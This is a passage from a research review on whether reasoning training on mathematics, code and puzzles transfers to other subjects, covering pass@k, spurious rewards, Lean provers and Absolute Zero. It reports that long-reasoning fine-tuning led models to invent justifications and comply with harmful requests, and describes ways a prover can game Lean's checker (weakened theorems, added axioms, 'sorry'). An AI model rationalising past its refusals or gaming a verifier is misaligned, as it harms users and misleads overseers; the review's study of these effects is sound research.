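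SFT with long reasoning did not work for every model. When Ren and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen3 on the same mathematics data, the 14-billion-parameter model gained most, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse, even in mathematics. The smaller model kept writing long answers, apparently imitating the style of reasoning without its substance. Scores in most subjects, including mathematics, also eventually fell when training used a high learning rate that never decreased.

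After training on long mathematical reasoning, the models also complied more often with harmful requests. In 67.3% of responses to such requests, the model generated a justification for helping, for example that the answer was educational, and then complied. The figure was 31.0% after training on the same solutions without the long reasoning and 6.3% for the base model. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles, and that it applied this to its own tendency to refuse.

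They also compared SFT with reinforcement learning on the same problems, using the same number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning benchmarks, and the results for general abilities were mixed. This does not prove that SFT is better, because they did not match total computation, and they caution that reinforcement learning depends heavily on its settings. But their results show that transfer does not require on-policy training. The advantage of on-policy training may be that it largely avoids the dip, because the model does not first have to learn an unfamiliar style of reasoning.

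### Where the reasoning differs

Tests in mathematics, science and programming leave out much professional work. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) added benchmarks in law, finance and medicine, which they group with fact-checking as knowledge-intensive reasoning. In one study, they compared 18 open models with their versions before reinforcement learning. In a second, they did the training themselves.

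On average, the 18 models gained 2.87 points on tasks from their training domains and lost 3.19 points on other tasks, but results varied widely. The 7-billion-parameter coding model from the Absolute Zero project gained 30 points on code and lost 23 on other tasks, while the 14-billion-parameter version gained about 25 points on both.

Eight of the 18 models got worse even in their training domains, so they had no gain to transfer. Some base scores were implausibly low. Before training in finance, one model answered only 3.26% of a set of medical questions correctly, although the only possible answers were yes, no and maybe. As in the previous study, trouble with the answer format could hide or exaggerate transfer.

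The second study is more informative because Hu and colleagues used the same starting model and training method throughout. They trained three copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, each on 40,000 problems from one domain, and compared them with the original.

| Trained on | Effect on mathematics | Effect on code | Effect on knowledge-intensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Better | Better | Worse |
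| Code | No reliable transfer | Better | Worse |
| Knowledge-intensive reasoning | Better | No noticeable loss | Worse |

The mathematics model gained 3.13 points in mathematics but lost an average of 1.81 points elsewhere, because its losses on knowledge-intensive questions outweighed its gains in code. None of the three models had a statistically significant overall gain outside its training domain.

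Hu and colleagues conclude that gains carry over between tasks with similar patterns of reasoning. Mathematics and code both have precise rules and fixed sequences of steps. A legal or financial question may instead require weighing conflicting evidence from a long document, and practice at algebra helps little with that. The conclusion resembles Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of common elements, except that the common element here is a way of reasoning.

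The third row of the table is harder to explain. Hu and colleagues suggest that knowledge-intensive reasoning is broad enough to include the skills mathematics needs, but too varied for practice in one part to help with another. A simpler possible explanation is that the training questions had little in common with the tests, despite sharing a label. For example, practice on general academic questions does not teach a model contract law or the effects of a drug.

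Hu and colleagues started from a model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers, while Huan and colleagues started from a base model. This may explain much of the difference between their results. Some of the transfer in Huan and colleagues' experiment could have come from learning to write out reasoning, which Hu and colleagues' model could already do. In the text-game experiments, a model prepared similarly to Hu and colleagues' also gained far less than base models did.

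The two studies' results are more consistent on specialist knowledge. The model Huan and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning gained 15.1 points in science, where many questions require calculation, but only 2.6 points on healthcare exams.

Further runs on mathematics tested whether the weak transfer depended on the method or the model. A different reinforcement learning algorithm gave a similar result: scores rose by 3.96 points in mathematics and fell by 1.27 elsewhere. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, scores rose by 6.47 points in mathematics and 1.41 elsewhere, a transfer ratio of about 0.22. Hu and colleagues emphasise that the gap between the two changes stayed near 5 points in every run. But with Llama, scores in other subjects rose slightly instead of falling.

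The gap widened with longer training, then levelled off after about one pass through the data. Ren and colleagues found the reverse with SFT. This may be because a base model learning to reason from examples first has to get through the dip, while a model that already reasons mostly learns methods specific to the new subject. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

### Which subjects gain from others

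*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared six subjects: mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. In the simulation tasks, a model must work out a program's output or input without running it, and in the table tasks, it answers questions about data in one or more tables. A program could check the answers in most subjects, but science answers varied too much in wording, so a small language model judged whether they matched the correct ones.

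The researchers used 3,000 problems from each subject to train two base models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. Each run used either a single subject or all six and continued until the scores stopped rising, so that an early stage of learning to follow instructions would not distort the comparison.

The models improved readily at mathematics, code and science after training on other subjects, but improved meaningfully at logic, simulation and tables only after training on the same subject. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, which includes a lot of mathematics, code and science. Training on any subject might then be enough to bring out what a model already knows about these three, while it would have to learn something new to improve at the less familiar subjects. Both model sizes showed this pattern, but the experiment did not vary how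 much of each subject the models had seen in pretraining. For each run, the researchers reported the checkpoint with the best average across all the test tasks, which favours checkpoints with good transfer.

In the same study, removing easy problems from the training data improved results in the subject the problems came from but worsened results in other subjects. A developer who chooses data only to maximise a mathematics score could therefore reduce transfer without noticing.

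*Transferability for General Reasoning* reports a different result for simulation, using largely the same six sources of problems. Reinforcement learning on tables raised simulation scores by 14.6 points, while training on mathematics raised them by 5.0. Training on other subjects can evidently improve simulation in some models. Mathematics, the subject researchers use most for this kind of training, was among the least useful for improving the others.

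This is consistent with Cheng and colleagues' finding that mathematics benefits from practice in other subjects. A model may improve easily at a subject through other training, yet gain little elsewhere from training on that subject. If a model has seen a lot of mathematics in pretraining, almost any practice at reasoning could raise its mathematics score, while more mathematics training would mainly refine skills that other subjects rarely use.

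### Choosing a mixture of subjects

If transfer depends on the subject, a developer can train on several subjects and adjust how often each appears. Cheng and colleagues trained two models on their full collection of about 92,000 problems from six subjects. Across 17 tasks, these models beat the best comparable open models by 7.9% and 6.7%.

The curriculum proposed in *Transferability for General Reasoning* chooses the subject for each training step partly by estimating transfer as the model learns. The estimate uses gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would affect the model's training loss, a measure of its errors. If *g* is the gradient from one subject and *g*ⱼ is the gradient from subject *j*, a small training step of size *η* on the first subject changes the loss on subject *j* approximately as follows:

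*L*ⱼ(*θ* − *ηg*) ≈ *L*ⱼ(*θ*) − *η*⟨*g*, *g*ⱼ⟩

Here *θ* stands for the model's weights, and ⟨*g*, *g*ⱼ⟩ is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions. Practice on one subject should then also help with the other, while a negative value means it should make the other worse. The curriculum compares only the gradients' directions and averages each subject's similarity to all the others.

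It combines this with learnability, which is high when a model solves some attempts at a problem and fails others. Each subject receives a score of

*S* = 0.2 × learnability + 0.8 × transferability

and subjects with higher scores appear more often. The researchers compared this curriculum with three alternatives, using at most 1,000 problems per subject. The table gives the average over the six subjects.

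| Training | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | 22.2 |
| All subjects equally often | 31.8 | 29.2 |
| Mathematics first, then the others | 32.0 | 29.7 |
| Chosen by learnability alone | 32.1 | 28.5 |
| Chosen by learnability and transferability | 33.9 | 31.3 |

Most of the improvement came from training on an equal mix of the six subjects, which added 14.0 points for the Qwen model. The transfer-based curriculum added another 2.1 points for that model, about 40% of which came from one benchmark of logic puzzles. But the curriculum also had the highest score on 10 of the 14 benchmarks for each model.

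The two parts of the score favoured different subjects. Science problems were the most learnable early in training, so the curriculum based on learnability alone came to use them about half the time. The transfer-based version shifted to table problems, whose gradients aligned well with those of science, simulation and logic. The gradients of mathematics and code aligned weakly with those of all other subjects and most weakly with each other, which is surprising given how much training on mathematics improved performance on code in Hu and colleagues' experiment. The curriculum used mathematics and code less often than equal mixing did, yet the models scored slightly higher in both.

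Training on an equal mix of the six subjects also beat training on any single subject, even on tests of that subject. However, the mixed runs could draw on up to 6,000 problems and the single-subject runs on only 1,000, so the advantage may not come from variety alone. A comparison with the same total number of problems would show how much variety contributes. Because the mixed runs trained on all six subjects, their gains on those subjects don't show far transfer.

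Mixing in general tasks can also protect abilities that reinforcement learning on a narrow set of tasks might damage. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2026) proposes RECAP, a method in which a model keeps practising general tasks during RLVR. The method shifts emphasis away from tasks on which the model has stopped improving and towards those on which its performance is poor or unstable. In tests on models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters that can process images, it preserved general abilities and improved reasoning.

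### Comparing the experiments

The table summarises the main controlled experiments.

| Study | Starting models | Training | Effect on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base | Mathematics, by reinforcement learning or short SFT | Reinforcement learning: better on all eight benchmarks. SFT: worse on six |
| Ren and colleagues | Mainly Qwen base models, 1.7 to 14 billion parameters | Mathematics, by longer SFT | Broad gains for the larger models, little or none for the smallest |
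| Hu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | One of three domains, by reinforcement learning | Mathematics helps code, but neither helps knowledge-intensive reasoning |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5 base models, 7 and 32 billion parameters | One of six subjects or all six, by reinforcement learning | Mathematics, code and science gain from other subjects; logic, simulation and tables need their own data |
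| *Transferability for General Reasoning* | Mainly Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | One of six subjects or mixtures, by reinforcement learning | Tables help other subjects more than mathematics does |

Most of these experiments use small open models, many from the Qwen family, whose pretraining included a lot of mathematics and code. It is unclear how the results would change with model size. Ren and colleagues found better transfer in larger models, while Cheng and colleagues found similar patterns at 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Among the existing models that Hu and colleagues examined, gains in the trained domain grew faster with size than gains elsewhere. Leading companies also train their models on many subjects at once, so a transfer ratio from a small model trained only on mathematics is a poor basis for predicting how those companies' models will improve.

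## Whether training adds ability or draws out what the model already had

When a model's scores rise in subjects the training didn't cover, the training may have added a new ability or only drawn out one the model already had. The two explanations lead to different predictions about the effects of further training.

Drawing out ability a model already has can improve its performance in many subjects at once, because a habit such as reasoning before answering helps in most of them. But once the model reliably uses what it learned in pretraining, further rounds of the loop have little left to draw out. A loop that adds new ability could improve the model beyond that point, although the new ability might be as narrow as AlphaZero's.

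### Pass@k

To distinguish the two, researchers let a model attempt each problem many times. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts (its pass@1). The chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds (its pass@256) is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. If training raises the model's success rate to 50%, pass@1 rises by 49 points but pass@256 rises by only about 8. The model could already solve the problem before training, so the training may not have added any ability.

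To estimate pass@*k*, researchers sample *n* attempts, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain at least one correct attempt. If one of four attempts is correct, three of the six possible pairs contain it, so the pass@2 estimate is 0.5.

Pass@k at a large *k* is only a rough measure of which problems a model can solve. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would give a pass@256 of about 23%. A model can also fail all 256 attempts at a problem it can sometimes solve. If it succeeds in 0.2% of attempts, the chance of this is 60%.

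A gain in pass@1 alone can still be valuable. A user with a legal question has no verifier to pick out one correct answer among 100 attempts, so raising the model's success rate from 1% to 50% would make a large practical difference.

### Evidence for elicitation

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The trained models did better when they had only a few attempts at each problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then overtook them.

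In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those problems and on 821 others from the same collection.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
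| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

By the end of training, the model's success rate on its training problems had more than quadrupled, but it could solve slightly fewer of them when given 256 attempts at each. On the 2024 AIME, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to 25 school word problems that a base model rarely solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The programming results followed the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass a whole set of tests by chance. However, all these evaluations were in the trained subject or close to it, so they do not show whether gains in distant subjects also come from drawing out ability the model already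 had.

Other experiments suggest that training changes little of what a model does. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems. Reinforcement learning raised its pass@1 from 10.3% to 19.8%, while pass@256 stayed at about 61%. The researchers then had the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's first choice of word wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions changed about 4% of the text and recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1. Making the base model begin every answer with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain.

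The trained model also often wrote "Wait" before checking its work. When Zhang, Lu and colleagues made the base model write "Wait" according to a fixed rule, its score fell from 10% to 4.5%, so the timing evidently matters. Even if the base model already knew how to check, knowing when to check is arguably a separate skill, so elicitation and new ability are not sharply distinct.

### Evidence for new ability

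Standard reinforcement learning has difficulty with problems that a model never solves. In DeepSeek's method, the weight that an answer gets in the update is

*A* = (*r* − *r̄*) / (*σ* + *ε*)

where *r* is the answer's reward, *r̄* and *σ* are the average and standard deviation of rewards for the group of answers, and *ε* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. As Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out, if every answer fails, then every reward equals the average and every weight is zero. The model learns nothing from the problems that it most needs to learn from. The pattern that Yue and colleagues found may therefore reflect a weakness of the method and not a limit on what models can learn.

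Giving partial credit is one way to train a model on problems it always fails. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) wrote puzzles inspired by *Manufactoria*, a game about building factories that sort robots. They invented a programming language for the puzzles, so the model could not have seen it in pretraining. On one type of puzzle, Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 128 attempts at every problem, and ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress.

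Sun and colleagues then rewarded the model for each test its programs passed, and later only for passing all of them. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of its programs passed every test. The success rate then rose suddenly, and the model ended up solving essentially all the test problems. This is hard to explain as elicitation, since the model had shown no sign of being able to write a correct program.

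The new skills transferred only partly to other problems. In other experiments, with programs that simulate bouncing balls, models coped with harder versions of familiar problems and with combinations of skills they had practised separately, but did much worse when a problem required a qualitatively different approach. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) similarly reports that reinforcement learning can combine skills if the model already has all the components. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found only small gains when a task also required an operation the model had not practised, such as splitting a set of points along a chosen dimension.

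Longer training may also add ability. ProRL, a 2025 method, extends reinforcement learning to thousands of steps. According to Sun and colleagues, it enabled the model to solve more problems in some puzzles that the base model did poorly on. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *BroRL* that a model trained this way stopped improving after about 3,000 steps with 16 attempts at each problem. Increasing this to 512 restarted the gains. A solution that the model finds in 0.5% of attempts has about an 8% chance of appearing among 16 attempts, but a 92% chance among 512, so the model gets many more rare successes to learn from. This model practised mathematics, code, science, puzzles and following instructions, so its improvement is not evidence of transfer from a narrow skill.

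An average can also hide new ability. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked individual problems while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Some problems that the model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but more became unsolvable, so overall pass@256 fell. Chen and colleagues blame continued practice on problems the model can already solve. If it solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 is already almost 100%. More practice can barely raise that figure, but it makes the model's answers less varied. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

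Training only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on hard benchmarks. This supports the paper's explanation, but the method based on that explanation produced only modest gains. On three of four benchmarks, its pass@256 was within half a point of the base model's. On the fourth, the 2025 AIME, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a difference of only three problems.

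Cai and colleagues got larger gains by showing models a few teacher-written solutions to problems near or beyond the limit of their ability, then continuing with reinforcement learning. After three rounds, average pass@256 across five models was 9.8 points above the starting models' average, compared with 0.5 points below it with ordinary RLVR. But the new ability may have come from the teacher, which a self-improvement loop doesn't have. Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. One model that DeepSeek had already trained to reason scored only 15.2% on MATH500, so part of the improvement may be in giving answers in the required form.

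A 2026 review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at problems it can already solve, and may add new behaviour near the limit of its ability. Most of these experiments fit that view. The puzzle experiment goes further, but it needed a reward for partial success, which many tasks do not provide.

### Improvement under random rewards

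If training mainly elicits ability, correct feedback may not always be necessary. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 rose by 21.4 points after training with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards depended on correct answers. Rewarding wrong answers could also help. The same kinds of reward often failed to improve Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models.

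Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a rule that limits how much one update can change the probability of each word. If the limit is 20%, a word with a probability of 10% can rise only to 12%, but a word at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching its limit. Without clipping, the effects of random rewards would cancel out on average. Clipping holds back rare choices more than common ones, so it strengthens the model's existing habits. Qwen2.5-Math often writes solutions as computer code without running it, and its answers tend to be better when they include such code. Under spurious rewards, the share of answers with such code rose from 65% to over 90%.

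Another explanation is that the pretraining data contained the test problems, which is called contamination. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a test in which models had to complete each MATH500 problem from its first 60%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark without contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards lead Qwen models to retrieve memorised answers instead of reasoning.

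Contamination may not explain every case. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards can also help on uncontaminated problems, depending on how strong the model already is. It also argues that the bias from clipping is too small to explain the effect. In experiments with OLMo 2, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that the effect depended on the starting model and the prompt. Even when the "problems" were strings of random text, adding instructions for solving a mathematics problem greatly changed the result.

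These explanations differ on what random rewards bring out, but none of them involves learning mathematics from the feedback. This matters for the cross-subject experiments described earlier, because many used Qwen models. Their gains were not necessarily all spurious, however. The model trained on Snake, for instance, gained a lot from correct feedback and almost nothing from random feedback.

### Reinforcement learning and imitation

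In *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025) concluded that reinforcement learning amplifies existing capabilities, while SFT replaces old skills with new ones. They trained OLMo-2-7B-Instruct on school-level mathematics questions, using the model's own attempts for reinforcement learning and DeepSeek-R1's solutions for SFT. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Before training | Reinforcement learning | SFT, one pass | SFT, three passes |
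|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 35 | 40 | 32 | 42 |
| School word problems | 80 | 78 | 73 | 56 |
| Graduate-level science | 27 | 28 | 25 | 25 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 62 | 59 | 57 | 58 |
| Following instructions | 68 | 47 | 22 | 33 |

SFT also changed the model's weights and next-word probabilities much more than reinforcement learning did. But SFT's learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was about 50 times higher, because neither method worked well at the other's rate. Rajani and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. Reinforcement learning also did considerable damage, lowering the model's instruction-following score by 21 points.

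Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested the idea more directly by finding signals inside base models that could trigger specific reasoning behaviours and training a classifier to decide when to use each one. Triggering these behaviours at the right moments closed about 76% of the gap between base models and versions trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% for versions trained by supervised fine-tuning. This suggests that reinforcement learning mostly taught the models when to use behaviours they already had, whereas supervised fine-tuning taught them new ones.

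Yue and colleagues also found that a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers did better than its base model at every value of *k*, so imitation had added ability. SFT may not have to replace old skills, since Ren and colleagues found that abilities lost early in SFT could recover with longer training.

### Controls that could settle the question

Four controls would help separate elicitation from new ability. Each would compare the trained model with another copy or test it differently.

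| Control | What it tests |
|---|---|
| The same amount of non-game data, in the same style and from the same teacher | Whether the gain depends on the skill practised. GameSmith's version of this control produced most of the gain without games |
| Random rewards | Whether the model needs correct feedback to improve |
| Several model families | Whether the gain depends on one family's habits or pretraining data |
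| Large-*k* tests on untrained subjects | Whether training makes new problems solvable or only raises the success rate on problems the model could already solve |

The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends routinely testing with random rewards and on several model families. Passing these checks would not prove that a model had learned something new, because correct rewards may simply be better than random ones at eliciting ability it already had. The large-*k* test addresses this more directly, but to make it fair, researchers should show the base model the required answer format and use problems published after its pretraining.

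Large-*k* tests also need questions that are hard to guess. On a four-option question, random guessing will produce a correct answer within 16 attempts about 99% of the time. Multiple-choice tests, a common way to measure transfer to medicine or law, are therefore unsuitable. Researchers would need questions with precise written answers, or experts who can check the reasoning behind rare successes.

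## Theorem-proving and code self-training loops

Outside games, theorem proving suits self-improvement loops best, because a proof checker shows definitively whether an attempt has succeeded. Programming comes next, because a computer can run the code to check it. Loops in both subjects have produced large gains on the tasks used in training, but there is much less evidence about their effect on the systems' other abilities.

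### What a proof checker verifies

A Lean file contains a theorem stated in a formal language and a proof of it. Lean's kernel checks that every step of the proof follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms, but not that the formal statement means what its author intended. If a translator drops the word "positive" from a statement about positive numbers, the result is a different theorem, and a proof of it may not prove the original.

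A system that can edit the whole file has ways to cheat. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) list three in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*: weakening the theorem, adding a convenient axiom, and leaving in "sorry", a keyword Lean accepts as a placeholder for a missing proof. Their system, EasyProver, freezes the text up to the end of the theorem statement, rejects any proof containing "sorry", and allows only listed axioms. Anyone with the same version of Lean can then recheck the result.

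Software tests are weaker verifiers than proof checkers. A sorting program can pass ten tests and fail on the eleventh input, while a proof that it sorts correctly covers every input. The proof still depends on a correct definition of sorting.

### AlphaProof and an open prover

AlphaProof trains on its own accepted proofs. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports its results at that year's Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics competition for school students. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the competition's hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together, the two systems scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal.

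The systems worked under different conditions from the contestants. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, while contestants have two sessions of 4.5 hours. AlphaProof also kept training on variants of the problems during the competition. Neither system solved either of the two combinatorics problems, so their skill was uneven even within competition mathematics.

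Researchers can examine an open prover more closely. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, started with DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model that DeepSeek had already trained heavily on Lean, and gave it 3,323 problems to work on for as long as it kept improving. Copies of the model play three roles. The Solver attempts every problem eight times per round. For each problem it has not yet solved, the Conjecturer writes an easier, related one for practice. The Guide grades these new problems. The Conjecturer's reward is

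*R* = *R*ₛₒₗᵥₑ × *R*_guide

where *R*ₛₒₗᵥₑ is 1 minus the Solver's success rate, or 0 if the Solver always fails, as in Absolute Zero. It is also 0 for the easiest 30% of problems in each round. *R*_guide runs from 0 to 1 and is high for a clearly stated problem that bears on the unsolved one. A practice problem that the Solver proves in two attempts out of eight would earn 0.75 with a perfect grade from the Guide, and 0.15 with a grade of 0.2.

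To compare methods over long runs, Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of problems solved so far:

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)ᴮ)

Here *C* is the number of attempts the model has generated, *R*₀ is the share of problems solved at the start, and *A* is the share the method would eventually solve. *C*ₘ is the number of attempts at which the method has made half of its eventual progress, and *B* sets how sharply the curve bends. For the full method, *A* was 67.1%, which is 7% higher than for reinforcement learning without invented problems. After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the problems than a 671-billion-parameter version did with four attempts at each.

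That comparison favours the small model, which had made about 1,600 attempts at each problem by then. The figures also include problems the model was practising on. They show that the loop can keep finding new proofs for a long time, but they don't measure transfer.

### Provers outside formal proof

In *MathAdv*, Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) ran one of the few tests of provers on anything but formal proofs. They collected 321 university-level problems and stated most of them in Lean. They also rewrote many in ordinary language, either as questions with a definite answer or as multiple-choice questions about which theorem would be most useful. The table shows the percentage of each type that each model got right.

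| Model | Proofs in Lean | Direct answers | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, base model | 1.3 | 25.9 | 53.1 |
| The same, after supervised fine-tuning | 9.1 | 32.1 | 32.5 |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 11.3 | 37.0 | 33.9 |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 10.6 | 4.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.4 (general-purpose) | 10.6 | 64.2 | 82.9 |

The first three rows follow one model through its training. Its direct answers improved along with its proofs, which suggests some transfer from formal to ordinary mathematics. Its multiple-choice score fell by about 20 points, all of it during supervised fine-tuning. The reinforcement learning stage, where the model learns from its own checked proofs, slightly raised all three scores. Several of the experiments on mathematics and code showed the same contrast between the two methods. However, the gains are small. The direct-answer percentages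 are consistent with a set of about 81 questions, so the 4.9-point gain during reinforcement learning would be four questions.

Goedel-Prover-SFT matched GPT-5.4 in Lean but did far worse in ordinary language. Its multiple-choice score was close to chance for five options. It also got worse at proofs when Yuan and colleagues added a plain-language hint about which theorem to use, while the same kind of hint helped two general-purpose models.

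Some of these losses may be failures to follow instructions. Bailey and colleagues report that DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a later model in the same family, followed instructions poorly because of its Lean training. When they asked it to act as the Guide, only 54.7% of its replies had the right format. Fine-tuning on 2,048 examples raised this to over 99%. A prover's low score on ordinary questions may therefore understate how much mathematical knowledge it has kept.

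A prover's success also depends on how a problem is stated. Yuan and colleagues had experts rewrite 30 theorems so that they looked different but required the same reasoning. For example, one version asks for a proof that all weighted averages of three points form a certain triangle, and the other asks for a proof that the smallest convex set containing the points is that triangle. Goedel-Prover-V2, the strongest prover they tested, solved six problems in the original form but not the new one, and solved none in the new form alone. The numbers are small, but the result resembles the students' failure to connect the fortress problem with the tumour problem.

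A second test, *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), uses 500 Lean theorems from projects that prove the correctness of software such as compilers and cryptographic protocols. These proofs rely on definitions that exist only in the project, whereas competition problems use a shared mathematical library. Even when given the relevant definitions, Goedel-Prover-V2 proved only 5.6% of the theorems. Among general-purpose models, Gemini 3 Pro proved 41.0%, Claude Opus 4.5 31.2% and GPT-5.2 12.6%.

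The researchers let the general-purpose models revise each failed proof up to three times using Lean's error messages, but did not give Goedel-Prover-V2 this help. On 100 of the tasks, a commercial prover called Aristotle scored 69%, compared with 65% for Gemini. Specialised provers can evidently do well at software proofs, though Goedel-Prover-V2 did not gain that ability from its training on mathematics.

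Both tests are limited to mathematics or Lean. There is very little evidence on whether training on proofs makes a model better at law, medicine or planning, and the results above give little reason to expect a large effect.

### General-purpose models overtook the specialists

Goedel-Prover-V2 was the strongest open prover when it appeared in the summer of 2025. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) attributes the prover's performance to practice on increasingly difficult problems and to training in using Lean's error messages to correct proofs. *Gödel's Poetry* (2025) reports that the prover solved 86 problems in PutnamBench, a collection based on a difficult American university competition.

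A little over a year later, Ganguly and colleagues' EasyProver solved 669 of the collection's 672 problems. It also proved formal versions of all six problems from the 2026 IMO. EasyProver uses Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, without further training. General-purpose models had already reached gold-medal level at the IMO in 2025, and in 2026 they solved major open problems.

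EasyProver's contribution is the program around the model, in which one copy of the model splits a proof into parts and hands them to other copies. Each starts with an empty context and reports back only what it found, such as a finished lemma, so the first copy doesn't read the failed attempts. The hardest proofs used more than 300 copies. Yuan and colleagues saw a similar but smaller effect when they ran GPT-5.4 inside Codex, an agent program that can search Lean's library and read its error messages. With these tools, the model proved 21 theorems it had failed to prove alone. Most of these proofs were short, which suggests that the model could already find the main idea but had trouble expressing it in Lean.

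The general-purpose models' success at proofs shows that a model with broad training can prove theorems. If this is transfer at all, it is transfer from general training to mathematics, so it isn't evidence that training on proofs improves general capability. These models may also have practised proofs, along with many other things. Ganguly and colleagues added no training of their own, but their study doesn't show how much Lean the model had seen before. To find out whether proof training improves other abilities, a developer would need an active control and tests in subjects far from mathematics.

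### Absolute Zero at different sizes

Absolute Zero, in which a model writes and solves its own coding exercises, has had more encouraging results. The model starts with one program, which returns its input unchanged, and builds up its own stock of exercises. The system runs each new program twice in Python and rejects it if the results differ, because the exercise would have no fixed answer to mark. When the exercise is to work out a missing program, the model sees half of the inputs and outputs and has to write a program that also works on the other half, so it can't succeed by listing the answers it has seen.

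Zhao and colleagues ran the loop on models of several sizes. None of the tests below is exactly like the exercises. In the programming tests, the model writes a program to meet a written description, and the mathematics tests range from school competition problems to university problems.

| Starting model | Programming, before | Programming, after | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
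| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 51.2 | 54.9 | 18.8 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 56.6 | 61.6 | 23.9 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 60.0 | 63.6 | 20.2 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 | 55.2 | 27.5 | 38.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 | 31.6 | 3.4 | 6.8 |

The gain in mathematics grows with the size of the coder model, from 7.7 points to 15.2 and then 22.8. Zhao and colleagues see this as a sign that the method will work even better on stronger models. On tests close to the training exercises, the smallest model stopped improving after about 200 steps, while the two larger models kept improving.

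Oddly, though, practice at code helped much more with mathematics than with code. For the largest model, the mathematics gain was more than six times the programming gain. That model also started with a lower mathematics score than the model half its size. The practice probably brought out a good deal of mathematical ability that the model already had but was not using. The scores of other Qwen models support this reading. The ordinary instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B scores 37.0 in mathematics without the loop, close to the 38.4 that the untuned version reached with Absolute Zero.

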